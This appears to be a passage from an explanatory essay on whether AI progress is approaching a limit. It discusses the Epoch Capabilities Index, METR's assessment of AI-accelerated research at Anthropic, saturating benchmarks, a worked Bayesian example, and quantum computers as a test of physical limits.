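If AI were close to a general limit in late 2026, broad measures of capability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, one of the broadest, should have been flattening. A single benchmark, or standard test, is useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the Epoch AI paper behind the index, combines many benchmarks into one scale that covers a wider range of capability.

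The method comes from the statistics of school examinations. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D, and a model's expected score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where s describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. When s(C − D) is 2, it scores 88 percent, and when it is 4, it scores 98 percent. A computer finds the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through others that took both.

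According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch AI's capability index draws on benchmarks in coding, mathematics, agentic work, knowledge and writing, and Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation doesn't use models' release dates or training compute, but capability still rises in roughly a straight line over time.

Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record index score of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 would have led to about 168 by November 2026, so the new record came five or six months early. This comparison depends on two models and would change with a different starting point, but the index shows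 no sign of slowing.

The index has no natural unit, so a straight line doesn't mean that intelligence grows by equal amounts. It also covers only skills that someone has turned into a test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on work its staff needed done and that none, including the two at the top of the index, met its standard for an employee. A single trial can't show whether performance at such work is flattening, but it does show that a record score on the index doesn't guarantee reliable work.

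### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the pace of progress comes from inside a laboratory. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI.

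Most of the numbers that METR could publish come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes them:

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
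| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR suggests two reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent gains look larger than they were, or its models may be less tuned to the benchmarks than other companies' models.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in the pace of progress. The unreleased internal models fit a lasting acceleration much better.

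METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI's help with research, but is very uncertain about this estimate. If this is right, the feedback loop behind Good's forecast is already running, at least weakly. AI still couldn't make very important contributions to model training without human help, but researchers described "signs of life".

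The published assessment contains little about limits. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But before publication, Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors. METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment.

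The measurements are also too rough to detect the early slowing in an S-curve. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth would be only 10 percent slower than with no ceiling, and METR's confidence interval is far wider than that. The acceleration is, however, evidence against limits that would slow progress gradually, starting long before they were reached.

Returns to research may be falling even as progress speeds up. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers. If extra computation and better methods normally each contribute half of models' improvement, and computation keeps growing at its old pace, methods must improve three times as fast to double overall progress. If research depends equally on labour and experiments, tripling that pace takes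 nine times as much labour.

Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress takes four to nine times as much research labour, and she raises this to about ten times for today because the easiest improvements have already been made. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their speed-up at about 12 times. If these figures are right, roughly ten times as much research labour has doubled the pace of progress. Progress has accelerated because AI adds labour faster than the problems get harder, which weakens the case for treating that ratio as a sign of a limit.

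### Trends that have flattened

Several measures had flattened or were about to by late 2026. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already answer nearly every question correctly. Scores then level off because they are close to the test's maximum, which would happen even if capability were growing faster than ever.

METR's best-known measure has the same problem. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The tasks in the test take at most 16 hours, and Ord notes that METR doesn't use the test to estimate longer horizons. If the time horizon of a model series grew tenfold a year, it would go from one hour to 16 in about 14 months, after which the test could no longer measure it.

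The growth of time horizons may also slow for reasons unrelated to physics. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on a discussion forum, estimated that they were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It attributed the faster growth to developers rapidly increasing the computation they used for reinforcement learning, which had been a small part of their budgets. Once it became a large part, spending on it could no longer grow so quickly, so the post expected slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Because budget constraints alone could cause such a slowdown, it would be poor evidence of a limit on intelligence.

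GPT models also no longer grow about a hundredfold with each generation, but their capability has kept rising. If a limit were near, capability should instead stop rising while computation continues to increase.

### How much should a stall change one's mind?

Probabilities make it easier to see how strong a piece of evidence is. As an invented example, suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a limit so near that it would probably stop progress within a year. If the limit exists, the chance of a stall this year is 90 percent. If it doesn't, the chance is still 30 percent, because a chip shortage or a recession could also cause a stall.

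After a year's stall, the probability of a near limit is

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.09 ÷ 0.36 = 25 percent

A stall is three times as likely with a limit as without one, but a limit was improbable to begin with, so an ordinary cause is still three times as likely. If progress is steady instead, the calculation is

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.01 ÷ 0.64 = 1.6 percent

The result depends heavily on how likely the same observation would be without a limit:

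| Observation | Chance if a limit is near | Chance if not | Probability of a limit before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year's stall | 90% | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| A year's stall that budget cuts had made likely | 90% | 80% | 10% | 11% |
| A second stall with a fresh cause | 90% | 30% | 25% | 50% |
| A second stall while the same shortage may continue | 90% | 60% | 25% | 33% |
| A year of steady progress | 10% | 70% | 10% | 1.6% |
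| Steady progress, if the limit gives little warning | 50% | 70% | 10% | 7% |

A stall in progress is the strongest evidence of a nearby limit when money, chips and data are plentiful and nobody expected the stall. Two consecutive years of slow progress are weaker evidence than they seem if one long shortage caused both.

The last row reflects the problem with S-curves. Someone who expects almost no warning before a limit should be less reassured by a year of good progress. Steady progress now is no evidence against a limit a thousand times higher than today's level, because such a limit would have no visible effect yet.

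With these invented numbers, the probability of a near limit would be between 2 and 7 percent given the evidence of late 2026. The acceleration that METR found is probably slightly stronger evidence against a near limit than steady progress would be.

### Quantum computers as a test of physics

Engineers are trying to build large quantum computers, and their work could reveal an unknown limit on computation. According to known physics, these machines should work. But Aaronson, who has spent his career studying them, wrote in *The Singularity Is Far* that he had never taken it for granted that one could be built. A distant goal leaves a lot of time to discover an unexpected obstacle.

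The main difficulty is noise, which disturbs quantum bits far more easily than ordinary ones. In the 1990s theorists proved that engineers can overcome it by spreading each bit of information over many physical quantum bits. The method works if the error rate of each operation is below a threshold, about 1 percent for the most popular scheme, and if errors in different places are mostly independent. In a demonstration published in December 2024, Google stored one protected bit in a grid of quantum bits and enlarged the grid from 3 by 3 to 5 by 5 and then to 7 by 7. The error rate fell by slightly more than half each time. Ten more such reductions would lower it about 2,000-fold.

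Large quantum computers could still fail for practical reasons, such as being too expensive or needing too many wires and lasers, but that would reveal nothing new about nature. A failure because of a physical limit would look more like Bertozzi's experiment. Machines made from superconducting circuits, trapped ions and single atoms would all stop improving at about the same size, even though every component's error rate was well below the threshold.

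Physicists would then have to give up one of the theorem's assumptions. Errors in distant parts of a machine might be linked in a way that engineers can't remove, as the mathematician Gil Kalai has long argued. Or quantum mechanics might fail in large systems, although it has passed every test for a century. Either would be a major discovery and would confirm Markov's suggestion that the trouble with quantum computers points to an unknown limit.

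Such a limit need not affect ordinary AI. Transistors depend on quantum effects in silicon, but each bit in a chip is either 0 or 1, and the chip never has to hold millions of bits in a delicate combination of both. AI developers would lose a possible tool for simulating molecules and materials. But if nature can't sustain large quantum states, ordinary computers may be able to simulate it more easily than physicists now believe.

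The discovery of a new physical limit would make other undiscovered limits more believable, since physicists would have missed one. It still wouldn't show that a limit is near human intelligence, because the chips that AI already uses would work as they did before.
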